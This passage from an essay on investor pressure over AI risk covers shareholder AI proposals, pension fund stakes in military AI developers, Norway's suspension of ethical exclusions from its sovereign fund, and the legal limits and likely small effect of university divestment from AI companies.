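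A founder's control can occasionally make a company easier to change. Kemp and colleagues point out that such companies can move fast once the founder is persuaded, and that technology founders have given way to public criticism before. This is a reason to criticise founders in public rather than collect shares whose votes cannot win.

### What investors have asked of AI companies

Shareholders have begun to file proposals about AI. They voted on 18 in 2025, and eight won more than 20 percent of the independent votes, including five that won more than 30 percent, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Majority Action campaigns for this kind of shareholder pressure, but Sodali, which advises companies on their shareholders, also reports in *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI* that AI proposals drew nearly twice the support of comparable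 environmental and social ones, though no AI proposal had passed.

Most of this pressure is about how companies manage AI in general. Investors want written policies, clearer disclosure and boards that understand the technology. *The AI challenge*, from the British pension provider Scottish Widows, suggests voting against companies that are not open about bias and human oversight. An objector might welcome all of this and still think it does little to reduce the risk of extinction, since a company could publish an excellent AI policy while training a system it cannot control.

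Large funds have a financial reason to care about catastrophe. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, calls itself a universal owner, meaning that it holds a slice of the whole economy and loses money if one company damages the rest. If an AI company is reckless, such a fund could lose more on its other holdings than it gains from that company.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on 60 interviews and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most attendees worked in teams that vote shares in listed companies and negotiate with them. They discussed which aims investors could pursue and what help they would need, so the project is evidence that investors are interested in AI governance, not that they influence AI companies. It also found that people who work on AI governance pay little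 attention to investors.

Pension funds have more direct ties to AI developers than their index holdings suggest. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?* found that at least 182 have invested in companies on a list of 32 that offer generative AI for military or security use. The list includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the 32 were private, so outsiders could not file shareholder proposals there as they can at a listed company.

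The figure of 182 has limits. Private investors rarely disclose amounts, so the researchers counted the funding rounds that each investor had probably joined. Some of the 32 companies also have loose military ties. Thinking Machines Lab is on the list because one of its advisers joined the US Army Reserve. The campaigners were worried about the killing and surveillance of civilians, not human extinction, but a pension member worried about extinction could use the same findings to ask trustees why they fund AI developers.

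### Norway suspends its exclusions

Norway's state fund, the largest in the world at about $2.3 trillion, used to publish its reasons when it sold its shares in a company on ethical grounds. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies for months or years, and the central bank's board usually followed its recommendations. Danish pension funds were among the investors that relied on the fund's decisions for their own exclusions, according to Portfolio's *Mibe fektethet a világ legnagyobb állami alapja, és mibe nem?* (2026). If the fund had sold quietly, these investors would not have had its evidence.

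In August 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded the American company Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers in Gaza and the occupied West Bank. The American government objected. On 4 November Norway's parliament voted to suspend ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon (ECO, *Noruega relaxa regras de investimento do fundo soberano*, 2025). Seven technology companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shares, and he said that without them it would no longer be a broad global index fund (HotNews.ro, *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*).

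Opposition politicians thought the government was afraid of President Trump, which the government denied. Both motives may have played a part, and neither was about AI causing a catastrophe.

The fund made no ethical divestments during the suspension, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. In October 2026 the commission proposed letting the fund buy shares in large Western arms companies that it had excluded for making parts of nuclear weapons, HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reported. The commission also recommended changing how the fund decides on exclusions. The government will present its own plans in spring 2027, and parliament must approve any change.

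The episode suggests how large funds might respond to a campaign against AI companies. By the earlier formula for lost diversification, excluding 16 percent of a portfolio costs about 250 times as much as excluding 1 percent, if the shares are equally volatile. As AI companies grow, an ethical rule against owning them would cost more, and a government would have more reason to change the rule.

### Should university trustees divest?

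Universities have led most divestment campaigns, but American law gives their trustees less freedom than students tend to assume. Most of a large endowment comes from gifts for particular purposes, such as cancer research, and trustees must invest each gift solely for its purpose. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that a moral divestment is legal only if it serves the university's purposes of research and education and does not harm the portfolio unreasonably. As a test, they ask whether the university could lawfully have spent money directly on the same cause.

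They allow a possible exception for activities so abhorrent that any charity may avoid them, but think trustees need outside confirmation, such as a law. Legislators had condemned apartheid and encouraged divestment over Darfur. Even so, California's regents voted to sell only after the state agreed to cover their legal liability. No comparable law condemns developing frontier AI, so trustees who sold AI shares on these grounds would take a larger legal risk.

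Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also think divestment achieves nothing. They estimate that if every American university sold its fossil fuel shares, the sales would total $33 billion, while investors trade an average of $516 billion of American shares every day. This shows that universities could sell quickly, but not that selling would leave prices unchanged. Most daily trades are between people who will soon trade again, whereas a university that divests doesn't buy the shares back. Their other evidence is stronger: every university report they reviewed that estimated the effect of a proposed divestment concluded that it would have none.

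Kemp and colleagues reply that the duty to maximise returns is narrower than trustees claim, and that an institution founded to last forever should not help to fund its own destruction. A trustee who feared that AI could end humanity could say that extinction would defeat the purpose of every gift in the endowment.

The benefit of selling is small. If a university with a $1 billion endowment sold its $100 million in AI shares, AI spending would fall by about $1 million, once. On the earlier assumption of a 1 percent yearly risk, that would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 70 million. A fund that excluded AI companies might charge the university an extra 0.1 percent of its endowment, or $1 million every year. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff would rather universities used their teaching and research to address such problems, as Harvard did when it declined a general divestment from South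 Africa and offered scholarships to Black South Africans.
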